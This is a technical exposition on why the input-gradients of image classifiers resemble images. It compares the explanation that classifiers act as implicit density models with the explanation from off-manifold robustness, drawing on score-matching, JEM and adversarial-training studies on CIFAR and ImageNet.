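The plain gradient of a network with random weights is mostly noise, so most of the structure in an ordinary network's gradient must come from training, though not necessarily from learning to tell the classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that an ordinary classifier also becomes a rough statistical model of the images in each class, although nobody trains it to. Its logit-gradient would then resemble the image because following it makes the image more typical of its class.

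### Reading logits as log-densities

A probability density gives every image a non-negative number, and these numbers integrate to one. To turn a function into a density, one takes its exponential and divides by the integral. Doing this with all the logits at once gives a joint density over images and classes:

$$p(x, y{=}i) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{C} \int \exp f_j(x)\, dx$$

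The constant $Z$ is finite if one integrates only over valid pixel values. Nobody can compute an integral over thousands of dimensions, but $Z$ is the same for every image and usually cancels. It cancels, for example, when one applies Bayes' rule to find the probability of a class given the image:

$$p(y{=}i \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y{=}i)}{\sum_j p(x, y{=}j)} = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

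This is the softmax formula. Every softmax classifier therefore contains an implicit density model, though not necessarily a good one. The density of images within class $i$ is $\exp f_i(x)$ divided by another constant, which disappears when one takes the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) = \nabla f_i(x)$$

The logit-gradient is thus the score of the implicit density model for that class. It has two parts:

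$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) + \nabla \log p(x)$$

The logits $f_j(x)$ define an implicit density over images, regardless of class: $p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j \exp f_j(x)$. Cross-entropy does not constrain $p(x)$, because adding the same function of $x$ to every logit can change $p(x)$ without changing any prediction. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use this freedom to train $p(x)$ to match real images.

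### Two Gaussian classes

A simple case shows which part of the gradient contains the image. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and in each class the pixels vary independently, with variance 1, around a class mean $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$. The log-density of class $i$ is $-\frac12\|x - \mu_i\|^2$ plus a constant, so its score is

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) = \mu_i - x$$

which contains the image with its sign reversed. To classify the image, one needs only the log-odds:

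$$\log \frac{p(y{=}1 \mid x)}{p(y{=}2 \mid x)} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top x + \tfrac12\big(\|\mu_2\|^2 - \|\mu_1\|^2\big)$$

Their gradient is $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ for every image. The term $-x$ appears in both classes' scores, so it cancels.

In a three-pixel example, let the class means be $\mu_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\mu_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. The third pixel has the same mean in both classes, so it does not help predict the label. At the image $(0.8, 0.1, 0.6)$, the score for class 1 is $(0.2, -0.1, -0.6)$, which is largest in magnitude at the third pixel. The gradient of the log-odds is $(1, -1, 0)$.

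A network could classify these images equally well with either the logits $-\frac12\|x - \mu_i\|^2$, whose gradients contain the image, or the logits $\mu_i^\top x - \frac12\|\mu_i\|^2$, whose gradients are just the class means. The two differ by $-\frac12\|x\|^2$, which is the same for both classes, so they give the same cross-entropy loss.

The cancellation is exact only because both classes have the same variance. If both means are zero and the variances are 1 and 2, the gradient of the log-odds is $-x + x/2 = -x/2$. The image stays in the gradient because distinguishing these classes requires measuring how far the pixels are from their mean. Real classes surely differ in more than their means, so some of the image content in a classifier's gradient may be needed for classification.

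Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, looked at the same cancellation in photographs. They used Bayes' rule to write the log-probability gradient as the score of the class minus the score of all images, and estimated both scores with diffusion models. At low noise levels the two scores were almost identical, and their difference was perceptually meaningless. So most of what an accurate density model captures about a nearly clean photograph is common to all the classes. At very high noise levels the difference had little to do with the particular image, so they used medium levels.

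### Score-matching

Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that input-gradients become more structured, and better as explanations, when the implicit density of each class comes closer to the real distribution of its images, and worse when the two move apart. To test it, they needed to change this match deliberately. They used score-matching, which minimises the average squared distance between the model's score and the real one. Nobody knows the real score of a set of photographs, but Hyvärinen showed in 2005, using integration by parts, that it drops out of the calculation:

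$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12 \big\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid y{=}i)\big\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 f_i(x) + \tfrac12 \|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\Big] + \text{const}$$

The trace is the sum of the logit's second derivatives with respect to each pixel. It is negative if the logit decreases in every direction away from the image. The objective is therefore low when training images lie near peaks of the logit, where the slope is small.

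The logit $-x^2/(2v)$ describes a single pixel $x$ as normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $v$. If the pixel's true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the expression in brackets averages $-1/v + 1/(2v^2)$. This average is lowest at the correct value $v = 1$, where it is −0.5. It is −0.375 at $v = 2$, and 0 for a constant logit, which describes nothing about the data.

The trace is expensive to compute for thousands of pixels. The usual shortcut averages $v^\top \nabla^2 f\, v$ over random vectors $v$, and each such product requires two backward passes through the network. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced it with a Taylor expansion. If $v$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, the first-order change in the logit averages out and only the curvature remains:

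$$\operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 f_i(x) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_v \big[f_i(x + v) - f_i(x)\big]$$

One extra forward pass on a noisy copy of the image is enough to estimate the trace of the Hessian. For example, the Hessian of $f = -\frac12(x_1^2 + 3x_2^2)$ has trace −4. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to each coordinate changes $f$ by −0.02 on average, and multiplying this change by $2/\sigma^2 = 200$ gives −4. A small $\sigma$ makes the estimate noisier, while a large one makes the Taylor expansion less accurate. The estimate is also noisier when the logit has a steeper slope, but score-matching keeps the slope small.

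Without further precautions, training collapses. With a finite number of training images, the objective is lowest for a density with an infinitely narrow spike at each of them, so the trace runs off to minus infinity. Earlier work had recommended adding noise to the inputs, but this did not help here. Srinivas and Fleuret instead penalised the square of the estimated trace $h$, which gives the full loss

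$$\ell_i(x) + \lambda \Big( h(x) + \tfrac12 \|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2 + \mu\, h(x)^2 \Big)$$

On its own, $h + \mu h^2$ is lowest when the trace $h$ is $-1/(2\mu)$. With the paper's $\mu$ of 0.0001, lowering the trace below −5,000 does not reduce this expression any further.

They also trained a network to be a worse density model. This "anti-score-matching" raises the trace up to a limit of 1,000, so that noise tends to increase the logit. For comparison, they trained another network with gradient-norm regularisation, which penalises only the squared length of the logit-gradient. This penalty is one of the two terms of score-matching and by itself is unrelated to fitting a density.

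### Activation maximisation as sampling

One can judge a density model by the images it considers probable. Simonyan and colleagues had already visualised classes by starting from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise one logit, a technique known as activation maximisation:

$$x \leftarrow \operatorname{clamp}\big(x + \alpha \nabla f_i(x),\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

If the logit is a log-density, each step moves the image towards a peak of $p(x \mid y{=}i)$. The result is only a rough sample from the class, because the steps look for probable images, and random sampling would require adding noise at every step. The clamp keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

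Srinivas and Fleuret gave these samples to a separately trained classifier and measured how often it recognised the intended class. The published version of their paper calls this the GAN-test, which measures how realistic the samples are but not how varied they are. All four networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The first version of the paper, titled *Gradient Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, reported different numbers.

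| Network | Test accuracy (published) | GAN-test (published) | Test accuracy (first version) | Samples recognised (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% | 77.12% | 1.3% |
| Score-matched | 72.20% | 72.75% | 67.90% | 57.7% |
| Anti-score-matched | 74.87% | 16.40% | 76.56% | 1.3% |
| Gradient-norm regularised | 76.60% | 80.07% | 76.26% | 32.7% |

In the first version, the samples started from random noise and the separate classifier was a VGG-11. Starting from real images with a little noise gave slightly better results, 64.9% for the score-matched network and 37.8% for the gradient-norm regularised one, but only 1.5% and 1.3% for the other two. The baseline rose from 1.3% to 59.47% between versions while its accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy can't explain such a large rise. The cause was probably a change in how the samples were generated or scored. This matters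 for the hypothesis because there was no difference between the baseline and the anti-score-matched network in the first version, but a gap of 43 points in the published one.

In both versions, the baseline generalises best but ranks behind the two networks with smoother logits on sample quality, so accuracy doesn't explain the order. But sample quality is not the same as how well a gradient visually aligns with a photograph, because activation maximisation uses the gradients at a long series of artificial images. For gradients at real images, the evidence is mostly pictures. In the first version, score-matched gradients looked the most image-like, followed by the gradient-norm regularised ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not see a difference between the other two. In the published version, the anti-score-matched gradients looked noisiest on CIFAR-10.

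They also tested the maps on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 by removing pixels in order of gradient size and measuring the effect on classification. The score-matched and gradient-norm regularised networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. This agrees with the hypothesis, but they tested each network on its own map, so a smooth network may do well partly because missing pixels affect it less, however good its map is.

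### Is the baseline a density model at all?

The experiments show that changing the implicit density can change the gradients. To explain ordinary networks, though, their implicit densities would have to match the data to some degree. The unknown constant cancels in the ratio of two densities, so one can compare a real image with a noisy copy:

$$\frac{p(x + \eta \mid y{=}i)}{p(x \mid y{=}i)} = \exp\big(f_i(x + \eta) - f_i(x)\big)$$

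A good density model should give the noisy copy a lower value than the clean image. The baseline gave it a higher value, and the anti-score-matched network did so at even lower noise levels. Gradient-norm regularisation fixed the problem for small amounts of noise but not for large ones. Only the score-matched network gave the clean image the higher value at every noise level. The baseline also got worse at this during training.

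This counts against the hypothesis, because the network whose gradients it is meant to explain fails an easy test of density modelling. But the test is weaker evidence about gradients than it seems. Averaged over small random noise, the change in the logit depends on the logit's curvature, not on the direction of its gradient, so a network could fail the test and still have a gradient that points the right way. The score-matched network's success is also unsurprising, because the estimated trace in its training loss is the change in the logit under noise.

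Averaging ratios can mislead as well. Suppose noise raises the logit by 2 for half the images and lowers it by 2 for the rest. The ratios are about 7.4 and 0.14, and their average is 3.8, although noise lowers the logit as often as it raises it. A steep logit is enough to make noisy images look more probable, so the improvement under gradient-norm regularisation could reflect only a gentler slope.

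There is a more basic reason to doubt that an ordinary network's implicit density describes photographs. If its mean logit hardly varies between images, as the updates to the last layer suggest, $\sum_j \exp f_j(x)$ mainly measures how far apart the logits are. With two classes, logits of 0 and 0 give a sum of 2, while 5 and −5 give about 148. The implicit density is then highest where the network is most confident, and ordinary networks can be very confident about images that contain no recognisable object. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels until an ordinary network classified the image as a car with more than 90% confidence, but the result was still unstructured noise.

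### Smoothness as a rival explanation

Gradient-norm regularisation is the biggest problem for the density hypothesis. On its own, the penalty is lowest for a constant logit, which gives every image the same density. Yet combined with cross-entropy, it produced the best GAN-test result of the four published networks, 80.07%. Score-matching includes the same penalty, so its improvement over the baseline may come mostly from smoother logits rather than from fitting the data.

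The published paper's search over settings weakens this objection a little. Srinivas and Fleuret trained score-matched networks with 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The best scored 85.64% on the GAN-test, above the gradient-norm regularised network, and had a test accuracy of 75.37%. That doesn't settle the ranking, because it compares the best of 20 networks with one, and the scores vary widely between settings. Changing $\mu$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 at the same $\lambda$ lowered the GAN-test score from 85.64% to 63.96%. With strong score-matching and the weakest stabiliser, training failed and accuracy fell to 9.08%.

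The search also provides a small test of the link with generalisation. Seven of the 20 networks had nearly the same test accuracy (75.3% to 76.8%), but the quality of the images along the gradient varied a great deal, with GAN-test results ranging from 64% to 86%.

Separating the effects of density and smoothness would require comparing networks that have equally long gradients but differ in whether they were trained to match the data. The anti-score-matched network is the closest to a useful contrast, because its training changed the curvature without directly penalising the gradient. But raising the curvature probably also made the logits rougher, so either explanation could explain the network's poor samples.

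### Backgrounds as noise

Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should align the density. In the first version of their paper, they conjecture that the statistics of natural images are responsible. An object looks fairly similar from one photograph to the next, while the background is different almost every time. A density model of limited capacity would treat the background as noise and have small gradients there.

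Extending the Gaussian example shows how this might work. If pixel $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $v_k$, the score at that pixel is $(\mu_k - x_k)/v_k$. A typical pixel is about $\sqrt{v_k}$ away from its mean, so its gradient is about $1/\sqrt{v_k}$ in size. An object pixel with a variance of 0.01 therefore has a gradient of about 10, compared with about 1 for a background pixel with a variance of 1. The gradient would be brighter on the object even if it did not depend on the labels.

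In real images, however, a dog may be anywhere and any colour, so its presence doesn't give any fixed pixel a low variance. A network would need to recognise the dog to know which pixels should vary little, and that is already close to what a classifier learns. The conjecture also assumes that training with labels produces a density model, which is what needs explaining.

BlockMNIST offers some evidence against the density explanation. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues put the digit in the top block of every image, so the bottom block always contained the same uninformative pattern of lines. A density model should be very sensitive to a pattern that never changes, because an image without it would be extremely improbable. Yet the gradients of ordinarily trained networks were dark in that block. In this simple case, the gradient followed what helped tell the classes apart rather than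 what was predictable.

### Training the density on purpose

If an ordinary classifier is at best a poor density model, one can look at what happens to a classifier that is trained as a good one. Grathwohl and colleagues did this with their joint energy-based model, or JEM. Energy is the negative of the log-density, up to a constant, so probable images have low energy. They maximised

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

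where the first term is ordinary cross-entropy with its sign reversed. For the second, each update raises the implicit density at real images and lowers it at images that the network itself generates. The network makes these by following the gradient of $\log p(x)$ for 20 steps with a little noise added at each one, usually continuing from an image it generated earlier.

On CIFAR-10, JEM had a test accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for the same kind of network trained as an ordinary classifier. Most of the gap came from removing batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations), which alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to 93.6%. JEM's samples rivalled those of specialised image generators of the time on one standard measure, though not on another. Density training thus reduced accuracy only slightly, but greatly changed the images produced by following the gradients.

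The car experiment shows that this difference isn't confined to $p(x)$. It changed noise to raise $p(\text{car} \mid x)$ by following the gradient of the log-probability, which doesn't contain $\nabla \log p(x)$. With JEM, visible car features and natural-looking image properties still emerged. Training the density changed the features the network uses to classify, so we can't attribute all the image content to the part that cancels.

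JEM is hard to train. Training regularly diverged, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with other settings, and the repeated sampling makes each update take much more computation. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that later versions are more stable and need less computation, but either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a separate generator network. For the density explanation to account for image-like gradients in an ordinary classifier, cross-entropy alone would have to produce, at least roughly, the model of the images that JEM needs this extra training to learn.

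Ganz and colleagues shaped the gradients directly, by training classifiers with an extra term that rewards a small angle between the logit-gradient and a target picture. One kind of target was the difference between the two diffusion scores, and another was the class mean minus the image, which is exactly the score in the Gaussian example. Both produced perceptually aligned gradients, and so did an even cruder target that pointed from each image towards one arbitrary training image of the class. Gradients can therefore lead towards recognisable objects without a realistic density model.

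Training towards the diffusion scores had mixed effects on generalisation. It lowered the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 93.61% to 78.56%. It raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs more data, from 80.51% to 85.75%, probably because the extra term prevented overfitting. Both networks also became much harder to fool with small perturbations, although neither saw a perturbed image in training.

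Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison, in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture and data, shifting the training objective in steps from classification alone ($\alpha = 0$) to density alone ($\alpha = 1$). They then compared the networks' attribution maps with maps of where people had clicked on ImageNet pictures to mark the parts that helped them recognise the object. Agreement was highest at an intermediate mixture rather than at $\alpha = 1$, which suggests that a better density model does not always give a better map.

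This result fits the density hypothesis only in part. Purely generative training doesn't push a network to concentrate on what distinguishes the object, so the network's gradient could look very much like the image and still agree poorly with human clicks. The ImageNet networks also worked on images compressed by a pretrained autoencoder, which may have shaped the maps. Smoothness is another possible cause. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which blurring a classifier's inputs alone reproduced part of the human-like behaviour that others had credited to generative training.

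### Adversarial training as energy training

Robust models have the most vivid gradients of all classifiers trained only to predict labels, and energy offers one account of why. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, write the cross-entropy loss as a difference of two energies:

$$\ell_y(x) = E(x, y) - E(x), \qquad E(x, y) = -f_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_j \exp f_j(x)$$

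On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations raised $E(x, y)$, and that the next weight update lowered it at the perturbed image. After many such updates, the energy of the correct class was low and flat around real images. In an ordinary network, the energy was steep around real images and they didn't lie at the low point, so following the gradient led away from realistic images.

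Adversarial training changed $E(x)$ by amounts that fluctuated around zero, as expected from a loss that does not constrain $p(x)$. Consistent with this, the robust network generated better pictures of ships when Zhu and colleagues followed the logit-gradient than when they followed the loss-gradient, which includes $E(x)$. Their method JEAT, which attacks and trains the joint energy directly, produced better samples than either adversarial training or JEM, with a test accuracy of 85.16%.

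Later work has combined adversarial and energy-based training. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, report more stable training and better samples on CIFAR-10 than from a robust classifier or a JEM alone. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) builds on the fact that a classifier's decision doesn't depend on $E(x)$, so that energy can be used to judge how realistic an image is. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes adversarial images as lying in low-density regions, where an energy-based model should assign high energy. In Zhu and colleagues' account, however, adversarial training lowers the energy of these images. The two accounts are compatible because the first concerns $E(x)$ and the second $E(x, y)$, but they show that "low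 energy near the data" is not a single property that all robust models share.

Zhu and colleagues also computed the score-matching objective, without its unknown constant, for four networks. It was 6.97 for an ordinary network, 2.83 after adversarial training, 0.330 for JEM and 0.023 for JEAT. Lower is better, and they take the falling values as evidence that the models match the data increasingly well. But a constant logit would give 0, which is better than all four. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if these were independent with variance 1, a perfect model would give −1,536. The improvement from 6.97 to 0.023 could therefore come entirely from the energy becoming flatter.

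Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues separates image-like structure from accuracy more clearly. They trained three ordinary classifiers on images with different strengths of random noise added, and all three had almost the same accuracy on clean images. Following the gradients of the network trained with the least noise gave pictures in which it was hard to recognise any object. With medium noise the shape of a ship was visible, and with the most noise cars, birds and ships were recognisable. Zhu and colleagues interpret random noise as a weak, undirected form of adversarial perturbation that also flattens the energy around the data. Training with noise only teaches the network to give the same answer when the pixels change in ways that don't matter, since the noise contains no information about what photographs look like.

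## The robustness explanation: insensitivity to changes that leave the data manifold

Training with random noise is one of several methods that make a network more robust and its gradients more image-like. They all reduce the network's response to small pixel changes, most of which lead off the data manifold. If a network stops responding to off-manifold changes, only the on-manifold part of its gradient remains.

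### The effect beyond adversarial training

Tsipras and colleagues reported that the loss-gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with edges and other features that people notice. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used such networks to generate images. They sampled a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to one class's training images, then changed its pixels step by step to lower the loss for that class.

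On ImageNet, the resulting pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The score rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, and images made to convince one classifier often convince others. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, the robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). It was also only 45% accurate on ImageNet, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so a network can have vivid gradients and still generalise rather badly.

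Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing. They took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images and changed a picture by following the gradient of the chosen class's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the picture. The results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered fragments across the picture.

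SmoothGrad performs the same averaging on ordinary networks. One can exchange averaging and differentiation, so for random noise $\varepsilon$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\nabla f(x + \varepsilon) = \nabla\, \mathbb{E} f(x + \varepsilon)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of the image. For example, the derivative of $x_1 + 0.01\sin(100x_1)$ varies between 0 and 2. Averaging the function over noise with standard deviation 0.05 shrinks the sine term by a factor of $e^{-12.5}$, or about four millionths, and leaves a derivative of almost exactly 1. A SmoothGrad map is therefore the correct gradient of a more robust network than the one its user is running.

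For some years the evidence was mostly pictures, as the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out. Researchers also used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for different observations. Srinivas and colleagues list three: the gradients of robust models highlight the relevant parts of an image, changing an image along these gradients produces recognisable objects, and SmoothGrad maps look sharper than plain gradient maps.

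### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann and colleagues offered an early explanation. They measure robustness at an image by the distance to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $f(x) = z^\top x$. The shortest way to change the sign is to move straight along $z$, so the distance is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z^\top x|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

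where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $z$. This is exactly their alignment measure. For the image $(3, 4)$, the classifier with $z = (1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and changes its answer at a distance of 3. With $z = (3, 4)$ the cosine is 1 and the distance is 5, the largest possible.

A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient can't closely resemble each one. Adding a constant can also make a classifier robust at an image that its gradient doesn't resemble. For example, the nearest point where the classifier $f(x) = x_1 + 3$ changes its answer is at a distance of 3 from the image $(0, 4)$, but its gradient $(1, 0)$ is perpendicular to that image.

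ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added in each layer) come closer to meeting the argument's assumptions. Multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number, which implies $f_i(x) = x^\top \nabla f_i(x)$. If the network stays linear all the way to the boundary with the nearest competing class $j$, the distance to that boundary again equals the alignment, now computed for $\nabla f_i - \nabla f_j$. Biases add a term that can be large.

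To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and seven on ImageNet, with different strengths of gradient-norm regularisation. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet network, they found no correlation between an image's distance to the boundary and its alignment.

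In the ImageNet network, the inner product of image and gradient was also negative about as often as positive. A gradient that looks like a photographic negative of the image still counts as aligned, so the rising median reflects a wider spread in both directions. The linear argument may explain why robust networks have higher average alignment, but not why the gradient at a particular photograph resembles that photograph.

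### Relative off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues replaced the comparison with the image by a comparison with the data manifold. Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ its part perpendicular to the tangent space at the image. They call a function $f$ relatively off-manifold robust, with constant $\rho$, if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2} \le \rho$$

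They prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, this ratio equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. For small noise, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f^\top u$. If the entries of $u$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean square of this product is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. The perpendicular part of the noise alone gives $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, and $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio.

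If the gradient is $(4, 3)$ and the data lie along the first axis, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ changes the output by 0.0025 in mean square, and the noise's off-manifold part alone changes it by 0.0009. The ratio is 0.36, which matches the off-manifold share computed directly from the gradient. For larger noise, the equivalence also depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

This theorem describes one property in two ways, so it doesn't explain what causes that property. It leaves open why robust networks ignore off-manifold changes, and why an on-manifold gradient should look like the object when even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured. On the second point, Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look right to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, meaning they are confined to the tangent space and to the parts of the image that carry information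 about the label.

### The gradients of an ideal classifier

The Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true distribution of images in each class and computes the exact class probabilities. No classifier can be more accurate. By Bayes' rule, its log-probability gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$$

Each term on the right is the score of one class's images and lies in the tangent space, so the gradient does too. If we split the pixels into signal and distractor, and the scores of all classes have the same distractor part $d(x)$, then the distractor part of the gradient is $d(x) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, d(x) = 0$, which confines the gradient to the signal. Srinivas and colleagues use this argument to prove that the input-gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold.

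The data alone don't define the ideal classifier off the manifold, where every class has probability zero. Srinivas and colleagues therefore blur the distribution with noise, which gives nearby off-manifold images a small probability. Suppose an image has two pixels. The first is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always zero. If we blur the second pixel with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the ideal classifier's log-odds are $2x_1$, with gradient $(2, 0)$, because the second pixel's noise is the same in both classes and cancels.

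The cancellation needs a stronger condition than the paper's definition of a distractor, which requires only that the distractor's distribution be the same in every class. Suppose a photograph has two pixels, one on an object and one on a grey wall, and the brightness $n$ of the lighting varies. The object pixel is $y + n$ plus a little sensor noise, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label, and the wall pixel is $n$. The wall pixel alone contains no information about the label. But the best way to find $y$ is to subtract the wall pixel from the object pixel, so the ideal gradient points along $(1, -1)$ and is as large at the wall pixel as at the object pixel. The theorem holds if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known. Backgrounds in photographs may not satisfy this condition.

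Some datasets have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues mention datasets with many varied classes, where the background is itself evidence for the label. Even an ideal classifier's gradient could then cover the whole image.

### Why robust training removes the off-manifold part

Gradient-norm regularisation penalises a gradient's length without regard to its direction. But the on-manifold and off-manifold parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and the training objective becomes

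$$\ell(x) + \lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

The network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part eventually raises the cross-entropy, while shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't affect the cross-entropy on the training images. Srinivas and colleagues infer that the penalty should mostly remove the off-manifold part first and hurt accuracy only once it starts to reduce the on-manifold part.

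For a linear model, this is a simple proof. Let $f(x) = w^\top x$, trained on the squared error with weight decay:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(w^\top x - y)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The gradient is $w$ itself, so weight decay is gradient-norm regularisation here. Write $w = w_{\text{on}} + w_{\text{off}}$, where $w_{\text{on}}$ is a combination of the training images and $w_{\text{off}}$ is perpendicular to all of them. Then $w_{\text{off}}^\top x = 0$ for every training image, so $w_{\text{off}}$ has no effect on the training error but adds $\lambda\|w_{\text{off}}\|^2$ to the penalty. It is therefore zero at the minimum, and the weights lie in the span of the training images. For example, if the second pixel is always blank, any weight decay makes its optimal weight zero.

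Training on noisy images does the same to a linear model. If $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(w^\top(x + \varepsilon) - y\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(w^\top x - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

because the cross term averages to zero. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ thus acts as weight decay of strength $\sigma^2$. Averaging the output over noisy copies after training has no such effect, since it leaves the slope of a linear function unchanged.

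None of this proves the claim for deep networks, where penalising the gradient at one image also affects the gradients at all the others. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous theoretical explanation of why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and rely on experiments.

### Three regimes of robustness

They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm regularisation, randomised smoothing, adversarial training, and a penalty on changes in the output caused by noise. They varied the strength of each method from almost none to far too much. An autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers gave them a 128-dimensional estimate of the tangent space. They then perturbed test images by a fixed distance in random directions, either within this space or perpendicular to it, and measured the change in the network's output.

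With little or no regularisation, the networks responded more to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As regularisation strength increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold response also fell and accuracy dropped steeply, as expected from the argument about the penalty.

Perceptual alignment, measured by LPIPS similarity between the input-gradient and a diffusion model's score, rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels showed the same rise and decline. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but respond strongly to off-manifold changes. Bayes-aligned networks are accurate, mostly ignore off-manifold changes, and have the most image-like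 gradients. Excessively robust networks also ignore on-manifold changes, which makes them inaccurate and their gradients less image-like.

A network can respond less to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones and still have most of its gradient off the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, with 128 in the estimated tangent space and 2,944 outside it, 23 times as many. A network with a random gradient would respond equally, on average, to small on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length, but only 4% of the gradient's squared length would be on-manifold. For that share to reach half, the mean squared response to on-manifold perturbations would have to be 23 times that to off-manifold ones. The same reasoning implies that the ordinary networks' gradients have a smaller share in the tangent space than a random vector does, but Bordt and colleagues found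 a larger one. The perturbations may have been too large for the gradient to predict their effect.

Another problem is that the theorem about ideal classifiers concerns probabilities, while the comparison with the score used logit-gradients. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit-gradients of all ten classes. That sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, the part shared by all the logits, which one can change without affecting any prediction. They found the same pattern with the predicted class's logit alone, so the rise and decline don't depend on the summing, but neither version removes the shared part.

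In a separate test, Srinivas and colleagues used images inspired by BlockMNIST, each with a handwritten digit and the letter "A", one above the other in random order. Only the digit determined the label. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared the effects on the output. Noise on the letter changed the output of an ordinary ResNet18 less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet18. This supports the hypothesis about the signal without relying on an autoencoder or a diffusion model, though only for one simple, unchanging distractor.

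### What this means for generalisation

The theorem about ideal classifiers restores part of the old claim. If a classifier is as good as possible on the data and on slightly blurred versions of it, its gradients have no off-manifold part, and in that sense they are aligned.

However, a nearly optimal classifier may have gradients that point off the manifold, because its sensitivity to directions in which the data hardly vary has almost no effect on accuracy. In the two-pixel example with noise of 0.01 in the second pixel, the ideal log-odds are $2x_1$, and the classifier is right 84.134% of the time. Adding $5x_2$ to the log-odds changes the gradient to $(2, 5)$, which points mostly off the manifold, but accuracy only falls to 84.127%. No realistic test set could reveal the difference, even if it contained the blurred images.

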